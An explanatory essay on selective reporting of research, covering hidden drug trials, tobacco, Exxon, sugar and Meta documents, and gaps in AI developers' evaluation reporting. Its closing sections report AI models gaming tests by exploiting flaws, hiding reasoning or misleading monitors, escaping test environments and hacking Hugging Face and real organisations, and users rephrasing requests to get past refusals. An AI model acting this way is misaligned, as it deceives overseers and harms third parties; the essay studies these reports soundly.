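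This reply is a good reason not to treat 1 or 2 per cent as the true rate, but a weaker reason to suspect that large companies routinely invent data to win approval. The FDA has the raw data from approval trials and also carries out inspections, so it is more likely than a journal to find fabrication. Fabrication by a company would also usually require several employees to keep a secret, whereas a trial can go unpublished without anyone doing anything. In large companies' approval trials, withholding has therefore probably been much more common than fabrication directed by the sponsor. This argument applies less to small firms, individual clinics and trials that no regulator examines.

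### Why one fabricated trial can do more harm

Inventing a trial can distort the average result more than hiding one, because a fabricator can choose any result while a company that withholds trials is limited to the results it got. Suppose ten equally large trials of a drug have an average effect size of 0.20. If the company hides one that found no effect, the average of the rest rises to 0.22. If someone instead adds an invented trial of the same size with an effect size of 0.80, the average rises to 0.25, more than twice the increase. The fabricator can also invent more patients, which gives the false trial more weight in a meta-analysis.

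False data can spread widely before anyone removes them. According to the Association of Anaesthetists, in *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials*, the World Health Organization based its guidelines on giving patients extra oxygen during surgery partly on papers by one research group. It has revised the guidelines, and journals have retracted the papers. The French drug bulletin Prescrire found that other researchers had cited the RECORD 4 article in six systematic reviews and 86 indexed articles by June 2015, four months after Seife's paper appeared.

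Even a single clinic's data can change a trial's conclusion if the result is close to the threshold for significance. In a large trial of apixaban, another blood thinner, a Chinese site had apparently altered patient records. Without that site's patients, the drug's effect on deaths was no longer statistically significant. FDA staff recommended also excluding 23 other suspect sites in China, and when they did, the effect became significant again. The benefit may therefore be real, but the journal articles claiming it kept using the full data, including patients from the site with the altered records.

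## Company documents brought out by lawsuits and investigations

Internal memos and reports sometimes record what a company's researchers found, when they told their managers and why the company didn't disclose the findings. A count of missing studies can't show those reasons. The documents on gabapentin and Study 329 also contained results that the journal articles had left out. The documents on tobacco, oil, sugar and social media cover research that no agency like the FDA required the companies to file.

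A company can hide a finding, or it can let its scientists publish the finding and then contradict it in advertisements and speeches. A full list of studies would expose a hidden finding but would not stop a company from contradicting a published one.

### The Brown and Williamson papers

In May 1994 a box of 4,000 pages arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. According to PBS, the return address named only "Mr. Butts", a cartoon character who tries to talk children into smoking. The pages came from Brown and Williamson, then the third-largest cigarette maker in the United States and part of British American Tobacco (BAT). The company later claimed they were stolen. Muckraker Farm's *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996) recounts that Merrell Williams had copied them at a law office in Louisville, and that the university put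 them online in July 1995 after defeating a lawsuit by the company.

The first batch of documents was leaked. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced a series of medical journal articles on them, also lists Congress and the private files of a former BAT officer as sources.

Times Higher Education's *Stubbing out the truth* describes papers from two tobacco companies, dating from the late 1950s to the mid-1980s. By its account, the companies had known since at least the early 1960s that nicotine was addictive and that smoking probably caused cancer. *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995) follows their nicotine research from 1962 to 1984. Employees consistently regarded nicotine as the reason people used tobacco, and in the early years company officials wrote explicitly about addiction. An internal paper from 1963 describes the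 business as "selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

In 1994 the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies told Congress that nicotine was not addictive. Without the internal papers, that testimony could have passed for honest scientific doubt. Two decades of research on nicotine addiction make it hard to believe that the executives didn't know, though a memo from 1963 can't prove what any of them believed in 1994.

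*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) describes how industry lawyers also helped choose which research the companies paid for. A sponsor that chooses projects with lawsuits in mind can avoid unwelcome results without suppressing any, because nobody runs the studies that might produce them, and a register of studies would not show the omission.

Courts later forced the industry to release far more. According to WHO, six million documents from seven cigarette makers and two affiliated organisations, totalling over 35 million pages, became public in 1998. A settlement with the state of Minnesota required the companies to put their records in public depositories, and a national settlement then required most of the companies to post the documents online.

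### Philip Morris's laboratory in Germany

These records include the papers of INBIFO, a German laboratory that Philip Morris bought in 1970. Two years earlier Helmut Wakeham, a Philip Morris vice-president, had argued that the company needed its own biological research so that outsiders' findings would not surprise it. The chief executive had serious reservations about doing such work in the United States but accepted it in Europe. When INBIFO came up for sale, Wakeham recommended it as a place for "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country".

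Philip Morris bought the laboratory through a Swiss subsidiary and appointed a Swedish professor, Ragnar Rylander, to pass reports between Germany and the United States. In 1977 an executive reprimanded a researcher in Switzerland for suggesting that the company send samples directly to INBIFO. He wrote that Philip Morris had taken great pains to eliminate written contact, and he proposed a dummy mailing address in Cologne if the existing route was too awkward.

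The company's legal defence explains much of this secrecy. A Philip Morris scientist wrote in a 1980 memo that, when the families of dead smokers sued, the industry claimed to know of no relationship between smoking and disease and to do no biological research in its laboratories. It could not have maintained that defence if a plaintiff had learned who owned INBIFO.

Much of INBIFO's work concerned sidestream smoke, which drifts from the burning end of a cigarette and makes up most of the smoke that non-smokers breathe. In an experiment reported in 1982, its scientists exposed rats for 21 days either to sidestream smoke or to mainstream smoke, which smokers draw through the cigarette. The rats that breathed mainstream smoke recovered by the next morning, while those that breathed sidestream smoke still had shaggy fur and made whistling and rattling sounds. The sidestream group also had worse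 damage to the lining of the nose. It took two to four times as much mainstream smoke to produce the same effects on weight, appetite, temperature and breathing.

INBIFO produced more than 800 reports on sidestream smoke between 1981 and 1989, but it seems to have published no paper on the subject until 1994. One experiment could generate several reports, so there were fewer experiments than reports. Even so, few document collections come as close to a full list of the research a sponsor had but did not publish. In an American court in 2002, Philip Morris still rejected the statement that other people's smoke causes disease.

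The research INBIFO did publish was often useful to Philip Morris. Several papers cast doubt on cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine that researchers use to measure exposure to smoke. Another linked lung cancer to green tea. From 1972 to 1989, only eight of INBIFO's 53 papers mentioned tobacco, cigarettes, nicotine or lung cancer in their titles, although about 80 per cent of its work was for Philip Morris, according to a 1990 report.

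The share of such titles rose to 48 of 76 between 1990 and 1998. In 1990 Philip Morris's lawyers had advised that American courts could obtain documents held in Germany, which removed one reason for secrecy. At least one executive at the company also wanted the research published, and in 1997 asked two senior colleagues to make sure that INBIFO submitted its completed studies of second-hand smoke to journals.

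The company also used INBIFO to try out experiments before outsiders did them. According to a document from about 1989, such work had allowed Philip Morris to predict the result of a planned outside experiment and to recommend that the German cigarette industry support it. Because the selection took place before the experiment began, an outside scientist could work honestly, publish everything and still give the sponsor the answer it wanted.

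### How the analysis changed in Project MIX

INBIFO also carried out Project MIX, which tested whether 333 cigarette additives made smoke more toxic. Philip Morris published the work in four articles in 2002 and concluded that the additives did not. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* (Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues, 2011) compared the articles with internal plans and reports.

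The plan of January 1998 called for measuring the amount of each toxin per cigarette. INBIFO then told Philip Morris that the test cigarettes gave off about 10 per cent more total particulate matter (the tar and other particles in smoke) than cigarettes without additives. Eight months later, at the company's request, the laboratory changed the plan to express each toxin per unit of particulate matter instead.

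Measuring toxins per unit of particulate matter instead of per cigarette can turn an increase into a decrease. In the final data, one kind of test cigarette produced 28 per cent more particulate matter than the control. If it also produced 20 per cent more of some toxin, the smoker would inhale 20 per cent more of that toxin from each cigarette, but the amount per unit of particulate matter would fall by 6 per cent (1.20/1.28 = 0.94). Across the three groups of additives, Wertz and colleagues counted 18 increases of at least 20 per cent when toxins were measured per cigarette and seven when they were measured per unit of particulate matter.

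Philip Morris's scientists defended the new measure by saying that it matched their animal experiments and that smokers choose cigarettes by tar and taste. Wertz and colleagues reply that people smoke to get nicotine, and there were 23 such increases when the results were measured per unit of nicotine. The articles included a table of results per cigarette, so a careful reader could have redone the calculation, but they left out the measurements of ammonia, which makes nicotine easier to absorb. INBIFO had found significantly more ammonia in the smoke of three of the six test cigarettes and less in two.

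Another of their criticisms is weaker. Most of the animal tests used only nine rats per group and found 26 significant changes. Wertz and colleagues kept the same averages, recalculated as if each group had contained 50 rats, and found 194 significant changes. But small groups often differ by chance, and this method treats those chance differences as if a large experiment had confirmed them. Even if an additive had no effect, a single comparison between two groups of nine rats would look significant about 40 per cent of the time when recalculated this way. Small groups can miss real harm, but this recalculation doesn't show how much these tests missed.

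### Exxon's climate projections

Researchers have also compared an oil company's internal forecasts with what later happened. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications for global temperature forecasts by scientists at Exxon and, after its 1999 merger with Mobil, ExxonMobil. They found 16 projections in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with their own models, mostly together with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

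Supran and colleagues called a projection accurate if it agreed with the observed warming within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections (63 per cent) did. Some documents contained several projections based on different emissions assumptions, and counting each graph or table only once gives 10 of 12 (83 per cent). Temperature projections can also be wrong because the forecaster misjudged future emissions. After adjusting for that, Supran and colleagues judged 75 per cent accurate by either way of counting.

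They also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's error with the error of assuming no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent. If temperatures rose by 0.20°C per decade and a model had predicted 0.25°C, its error would be 0.05°C, a quarter of the 0.20°C error from assuming no warming, so it would score about 75 per cent.

| | ExxonMobil's 16 projections | 18 academic and government projections |
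|---|---|---|
| Average predicted warming per decade | 0.20°C | 0.19°C |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |
| Uncertainty in the forecast | ±21% | ±16% |

The skill scores are the same after adjusting for emissions. Two of the 18 outside projections also appear among ExxonMobil's 16, but removing them hardly changes the comparison. The share of accurate projections is a less strict measure than the skill score, because a forecast with wide error bars is more likely to count as accurate.

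Exxon's researchers gave their managers about the same forecast as other scientists in the field, with similar confidence, and their range of uncertainty excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming. This is better evidence of what managers should have believed than the forecasts' later accuracy, which nobody could have known in 1982. Between 1979 and 1985, the researchers also estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable, and their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the UN's climate panel announced that it had detected a human effect.

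### Research in journals and doubt in advertisements

Exxon made most of this science public. Its scientists published dozens of papers, and the projection with the highest skill score, 99 per cent, appeared in a 1985 volume from the US Department of Energy. Some projections stayed internal at first, such as one in a 1982 briefing that Exxon marked as proprietary. But a competent climate scientist of the 1980s would have learned little from Exxon's files that was not already in the literature.

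The company's leaders gave the public a different account. A 1988 memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections were based on "completely unproven" models or speculation, and a 2000 advertisement in the *New York Times* made a similar claim. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that models were not good enough to predict how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million, although the projection in the 1982 briefing implies a difference of 1.3°C.

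The main charge against ExxonMobil is therefore that it contradicted its own scientists, whereas Philip Morris kept INBIFO's findings on sidestream smoke out of print. A law requiring Exxon to publish every study would have changed little, since few people who read its advertisements also read climate journals. However, five company studies had estimated how much more carbon dioxide the world could emit while limiting warming, and Supran and colleagues allege that, as far as they know, the company never warned its investors or customers about that limit.

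The charge is also weaker for Mobil's advertisements from before its merger with Exxon. Mobil was a separate company until 1999, so an advertisement that conflicted with Exxon's research did not contradict Mobil's own scientists. This objection does not apply to what Raymond and Tillerson said after the merger.

Courts did much less to bring out the oil documents than the tobacco documents. Journalists published the first internal memos in 2015. Supran and colleagues took their 32 documents from the collections of InsideClimate News, a news organisation, and the Climate Investigations Center, and from an archive that ExxonMobil had made public. They name no court files as a source. Dozens of lawsuits by cities, counties and states followed the disclosures. Patrick Parenteau, an emeritus law professor, told Fortune (2023) that the comparison with later warming would strengthen the lawsuits.

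ExxonMobil and its defenders deny that the company accurately foresaw the threat, but Supran and colleagues think their figures show that it did. Two of the three researchers have given expert advice in some of the lawsuits, so they also have a stake. But the memos and temperature records are public, so anyone who distrusts the comparison can repeat it.

### A sugar study that stopped early

A sponsor can also keep a result from appearing by ending the study. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) reconstructs one such case, Project 259, from the industry's internal documents. The Sugar Research Foundation, an industry body, paid W.F.R. Pover of the University of Birmingham about $29,000 between 1968 and 1970 to study whether gut bacteria affect how the body handles sugar.

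Pover reported that rats raised without bacteria and fed a high-sugar diet had much lower levels of triglycerides, a type of blood fat, than rats on a basic diet. This suggested that bacteria help turn sugar into blood fat. He planned to confirm this by exposing the same rats to bacteria and feeding them sugar again. An earlier experiment had suggested that sugar might raise the activity of an enzyme that other researchers had linked to bladder cancer.

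He needed about 12 more weeks to finish. In September 1970 John Hickson, who ran the foundation's research, told industry executives that the project's value was "nil". The foundation had paid for 27 months of work and did not pay for the rest. Kearns and colleagues found no published results from the project.

The foundation had reason to worry. In October 1969 the FDA had taken cyclamates, a rival group of sweeteners, off its list of safe ingredients because rats that ate large amounts developed bladder tumours. The documents do not show why Hickson rated the project as he did. Kearns and colleagues infer the motive from the timing and the industry's interests. They also accept that Pover may have failed to find other funding, or may have finished the work but had unpublishable results. The cancer finding was preliminary and concerned an enzyme, not tumours.

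Project 259 would be easy to miss in a follow-up of completed trials, because nobody seems to have completed it.

### Meta's research on teenagers

The most recent documents come from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal papers to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, and lawyers have since obtained more for trials held in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* summarises both sets. Meta had studied Instagram's effects on young users for at least three years. A slide from 2019 reads: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." A presentation from March 2020 reported that 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

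Asked at a congressional hearing in March 2021 whether Meta had studied its effects on children, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said he believed it had. Two months later Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that research suggested the app's effect on teenagers' mental health was "quite small".

The internal figures are weaker evidence of harm than they seem. The girls were judging what caused their own feelings, and a survey like this has no comparison group that stayed off Instagram. The 32 per cent figure also refers only to times when they already felt bad about their bodies. Mosseri's statement could be true of the average teenager if the app harmed some and helped others, but a parent who heard it would not have expected the findings on the slides.

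In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman, with Meta to pay 70 per cent and Google's YouTube the rest. The jury found that both companies knew their platforms could harm minors and had failed to warn users adequately, CBS News reported in *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. According to Thubron in *Jury reaches verdict in social media addiction trial*, that jury found the company had misled the public about safety.

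Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Thousands of other cases were still pending when the Los Angeles jury gave its verdict. Meta appealed against the verdict in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). On 26 August, it agreed to settle claims by 47 states by paying $17 billion and strengthening its protections for children, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

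### Signs of falsification

None of these documents proves that a company invented or altered data. The nearest case involves Rylander, the professor who passed on INBIFO's reports. Two anti-smoking campaigners accused him of secretly working for the tobacco industry and of "unprecedented scientific fraud". He sued them for defamation and lost. The University of Geneva's *Report of the inquiry into the case concerning Prof. Ragnar Rylander* (2004) examined changes to the database of a study he and a colleague had done on passive smoking in children. The inquiry saw the changes as a sign of Philip Morris's influence but found it impossible to prove that anyone had deliberately falsified the data. It did find that he had violated scientific integrity by hiding his ties to the industry.

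Lawyers and judges often use "fraud" more broadly than scientists do. The Geneva court applied it to Rylander's double role as an independent researcher and a servant of the industry, not to the database. The Los Angeles jurors found that Meta and YouTube had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", a legal category that does not require false data.

Companies did much of this research for their own use, which may explain the lack of falsification. Wakeham wanted Philip Morris to know more about its products than anyone else, and false data would have defeated that purpose. A company has more to gain by falsifying a study meant for a regulator. Project MIX is the closest example, since Philip Morris planned it while preparing for regulation. Wertz and colleagues think its raw data are probably unbiased, but one project is weak evidence, and people who alter data have good reason not to leave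 a record of it.

### What lawsuits leave out

These cases became public because something in them looked bad, so nobody can use them to estimate how often companies hide what they know. Suppose 200 companies do sensitive research and 10 of them hide a serious finding. If lawyers sue eight of those 10 and two of the other 190, 80 per cent of the companies in court will have hidden something, compared with 5 per cent of all companies. To calculate the 5 per cent, researchers would also need the files of the companies that nobody sued.

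The documents that become well known are also a selected sample. Plaintiffs' lawyers look for the most damaging sentences in a company's files, and a company with thousands of employees will have produced some careless ones. In Los Angeles, they showed the jury a document about attracting children to the platform as "tweens", which is informative about Meta's marketing but not about its research findings. The defence can present other documents at trial, but newspapers seldom report them.

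Researchers also choose which documents to use. Wertz and colleagues searched an archive of about 60 million pages by keyword and read roughly 500 documents in detail. A few critics of industry have done much of the interpretation. Glantz, who received the Brown and Williamson papers, co-wrote both the Project MIX and the Project 259 studies. Readers can check the quotations where the archives are public, but they can't easily tell which documents the researchers left out.

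Other gaps in the documents favour the companies. Thomas Osdene, Rylander's contact at Philip Morris, left a handwritten note asking people to send important documents to his home, where he would act on and destroy them. Ian Uydess, a former employee, declared that staff sometimes passed on results from Osdene's programmes by word of mouth.

A settlement can also end a case before the evidence comes out. Meta's agreement with the states cut short a federal trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The tobacco companies' settlement, by contrast, required them to publish their files.

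## What AI developers report and leave out of their evaluations

No public register lists the internal evaluations that AI developers begin, so outsiders can't count missing results the way researchers have counted missing drug trials. If a system card gives no result on whether a model helps people make biological weapons, the developer may have withheld the result or never run the test, and outsiders can't tell which without other evidence. Only known withholding is direct evidence of selective reporting, and the best-measured example concerns how much people like a model's answers, not whether the model is safe.

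### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The organisers convert the votes into scores. A model whose score is d points higher than a rival's should win this share of their contests:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51 per cent.

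Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers had tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena under code names, without having to publish the scores. To identify the variants, the team collected contests from January to March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. The answers indicated that 27 models came from Meta and ten from Google. The team found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for tasks with images, but no private models from academic laboratories. Meta's tests came just before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

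A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence. Several models whose answers named OpenAI or Google were the organisers' own experiments, and a few of the attributions to Meta depend on a single answer. But the team could have missed variants, since it saw only a small sample of the contests.

### What a developer gains by publishing the best score

Suppose a developer tests N variants and publishes only the highest score. On average, that score will exceed the true average of all the variants by

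m(N) × √(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, and e is the standard error from the limited number of votes. m(N) is the average highest value in N random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.00 for 27. With 3,000 votes per variant, e is about 6.3 points. The same reasoning gave the expected effect size for the best of twelve outcomes in a trial of a useless drug.

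| Variants tested | Gain if all variants are identical | Gain if true scores have a standard deviation of 20 | Part of that second gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 12 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 10 points | 32 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 42 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 47 points | 4 points |

The gain from picking the highest-scoring variant is all luck if the variants are identical, but mostly real if they differ, because the variant with the highest score is usually one of the better ones.

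Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain but reported the result in two incompatible ways. In a summary, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, while in the main text and an appendix, testing 20 raised it by about 50. By the formula above, a gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points among their scores, and a gain of 50 from 20 variants would require about 27. The simulation can't show which figure is closer to the truth for Meta, because Meta has not published its 27 scores.

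The team then ran a small test on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the organisers that the copies were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The team also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Each of these scores had a margin of error of roughly 20 to 25 points. If the margins are 95 per cent intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. A developer that can discard the lower score still benefits from that noise. The 38-point gap between the two different variants would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, even though their intervals overlap, so voters probably did like one variant more than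 the other.

### The organisers' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table for identical variants, and says this gain shrinks to nothing as new visitors vote on the published model. It argues that any larger gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

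LMArena's organisers are right that new votes remove the luck involved in picking the highest-scoring of several models. Similarly, a drug company does nothing wrong by testing 27 molecules and selling the most effective one, provided that a new trial confirms the result. New votes serve as that trial, but people who read about a high score on launch day see it before most of those votes arrive. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in.

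The criticism is stronger when it concerns comparisons between developers. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test several variants and choose the best. LMArena replies that its policy, public since March 2024, lets any developer test as many variants as the site has room for. It also says it helped Cohere test nine models before release in 2025. Both sides had a stake, since LMArena was defending its own product and most of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

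A high score also helps users only if they can use the model that earned it. Singh and colleagues note that developers did not necessarily offer customers the same version that appeared on the leaderboard.

Private testing also gives developers prompts from real visitors, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed. A developer can therefore raise one score a great deal without making the model better at everything. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

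### How much hidden testing a lead can survive

A reader who sees one published score usually doesn't know how many variants the developer tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore examines how many hidden variants there could be before a model's lead over a rival stops being convincing.

They start from the case in which none of the developer's k variants is truly better than the rival. The chance that the best of them still leads by more than m is largest when all are exactly as good as the rival, and is then

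average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))^k]

Scores are in units of their standard error. G is the random variation that all the variants' leads share, partly because each lead is measured against the same rival, and ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores. For a given G, the term raised to the power k is the chance that every variant's lead is below m.

The correlation matters because variants of one model get many of the same questions right. Twenty-seven close relatives offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 27 unrelated models would. The table shows how large a lead has to be, divided by its own standard error, to pass a 5 per cent test when the rival's correlation with each variant is 0.50:

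| Hidden variants | Correlation between them | Lead needed | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.64 | 1 |
| 27 | 0.86 | 2.31 | about 5 |
| 27 | 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 27 | 0.42 | 2.77 | 18 to 19 |
| 27 | No assumption | 2.90 | 27 |

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed questions. They examined 394 cases in which a model ranked just above one from another developer. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and in 391 cases the lead was too small to be convincing even if each developer had tested only one model. On that leaderboard, ordinary chance therefore puts far more rankings in doubt than hidden testing could.

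Hidden testing matters for the few leads that pass the simple test. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors. Yang and Chen allowed for uncertainty in the standard error and in the rival's correlation with the published model. They found the lead convincing with up to eight hidden variants if the variants' correlation was at least 0.56, and with up to 30 if it was at least 0.86. Under a stricter check, which also allowed for unequal standard errors and for hidden variants more closely correlated with the rival, the lead was not convincing with 27 hidden variants even at a correlation of 0.86. On a newer version of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked model led by 3.01 standard errors. That lead was convincing under the milder check with 27 hidden variants at a correlation of 0.56.

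An outsider can't look up the correlation. Even for five models that Yang and Chen trained themselves, it was 0.46 when they treated the individual questions as a random sample and 0.92 when they treated the subjects in the largest test as the random sample. The method also doesn't cover a developer that uses early variants' scores to build later ones. Yang and Chen don't claim that anyone tested privately on this leaderboard. They took the number 27 from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena.

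### How many developers disclose safety results

None of this shows whether developers choose among safety results in the same way. The available audits of safety reporting count what developers have published. The AI Agent Index examined 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and found that the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results.

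According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis did a larger count, reviewing 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It counted a disclosure only if it gave a specific result for a named model, such as how often the model produced harmful output or resisted attempts to get round its safeguards. It did not count general statements that the company had tested the model for safety.

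Only 31 releases met that standard, and for 22 of them the results were not yet available at launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

SemiAnalysis based these figures on a list of released models, whereas nonpublication rates for drug trials are based on a list of trials begun. Nobody outside the companies knows how many safety tests they ran, and they may have tested some of the 813 models thoroughly and others not at all. China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and SemiAnalysis says they do not require developers of advanced models to assess risks or publish the results. The companies may therefore have had little reason to publish even good results.

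The count also gives a minor release the same weight as a company's most powerful model, so 3.6 per cent is a poor guide to how much is public about the riskiest systems. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some of their major models, so a comparison would probably favour them. However, counting reports would not show which results those reports leave out.

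### Tests that nobody ran

A developer can report every result it has and still leave an important question unanswered. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic published a paper on 13 November 2026 that criticised tests that rely on single prompts and refusal rates. Such tests may not show what happens in a long conversation, where a user can rephrase a request or gradually change its context.

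Suppose a model gives harmful help in response to 3 per cent of single requests. If a user tries ten versions of a request, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 per cent. A system card could accurately report a 97 per cent refusal rate, but readers would learn little from that figure about how the model responds to a persistent user.

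Leaving out tests of long conversations is more like choosing a weak comparator in a drug trial than like selective publication, because an inspector who read all the developer's files would find no unpublished result. The omission may also be an honest limitation, since long conversations are harder to test and developers are still working out how to do it. The articles and audits so far don't show how often a developer avoids a test because it expects a bad result.

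### One model, three headline figures

The way an evaluator scores a test can change the result as much as the choice of test. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

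Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks. It completes 45 honestly, fails 30 and gets a passing score on the other 25 by exploiting a flaw in the test. Its success rate is 45 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 70 per cent if any passing score counts as success. There is an argument for each rule. A customer who wants the work done should count cheating as failure. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting all 25 attempts as failures could understate its ability.

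A difference of this size in the success rate can greatly change the time horizon. If a model's success rate fell by ten percentage points each time the tasks doubled in length, adding 30 points at every length would move the 50 per cent mark by three doublings, from 11.3 hours to about 90. METR's highest figure is at least 24 times its lowest, and METR did not regard the figures as robust.

METR published all three figures, so readers could see how much depended on the scoring rule. The article on the desvenlafaxine trials, by contrast, gave the favourable analysis far more prominence. A developer that published only one of METR's figures could choose it to suit the audience, using the highest to help sell the model or the lowest to help argue that the model needs no stricter safeguards.

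### Control over outside evaluators' reports

Developers also pay or give access to outside organisations to test their models, and can influence what those organisations publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* described negotiations in October 2026 over "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the companies. The month before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

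Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish. One source said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October. The companies were worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Another source, familiar with earlier dealings with the companies, said that information the companies regard as secret can also be important for judging a model's risks, which leads to arguments and redactions.

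Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

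Reuters's anonymous sources described bargaining positions that changed within days, so their account is weak evidence of what the companies will finally allow. But Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Neither the contract nor the talks show that a company has suppressed a particular finding. If evaluators disclose redactions, readers will at least know that something is missing, whereas doctors usually didn't know that trials had gone unpublished.

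In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, a Russian-language summary of the Reuters article, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the incident and removed non-public data. Researchers said the main conclusions had stayed the same. Changes in emphasis can still matter, as they did in the drug articles that put a favourable secondary outcome first, but readers would need both versions of the incident report to judge the changes made to it.

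### Staff accounts of unreleased models

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* summarises an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers, or had given misleading explanations that would satisfy the people monitoring them. They also said the systems had been difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. Employees feared that their leaders would put profit ahead of safety.

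OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements might delay some releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies IBTimes UK reported, neither company disputed the test results.

This account is second-hand evidence from unnamed people, with no documents that outsiders could check, unlike the papers on teenagers that Frances Haugen took from Meta. The sources described alarming results in unreleased models, but none was reported as saying that a manager had ordered staff to suppress a finding. The companies may simply not have published the results yet. If the sources are right, though, staff knew about serious problems that outsiders could not have learned about from released models' system cards.

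### Unflattering results that developers disclosed

Developers also publish results that make them look bad. OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that the company had misconfigured, as Anadolu Agency reported. In its November paper, Anthropic criticised the kind of safety test on which the whole industry relies.

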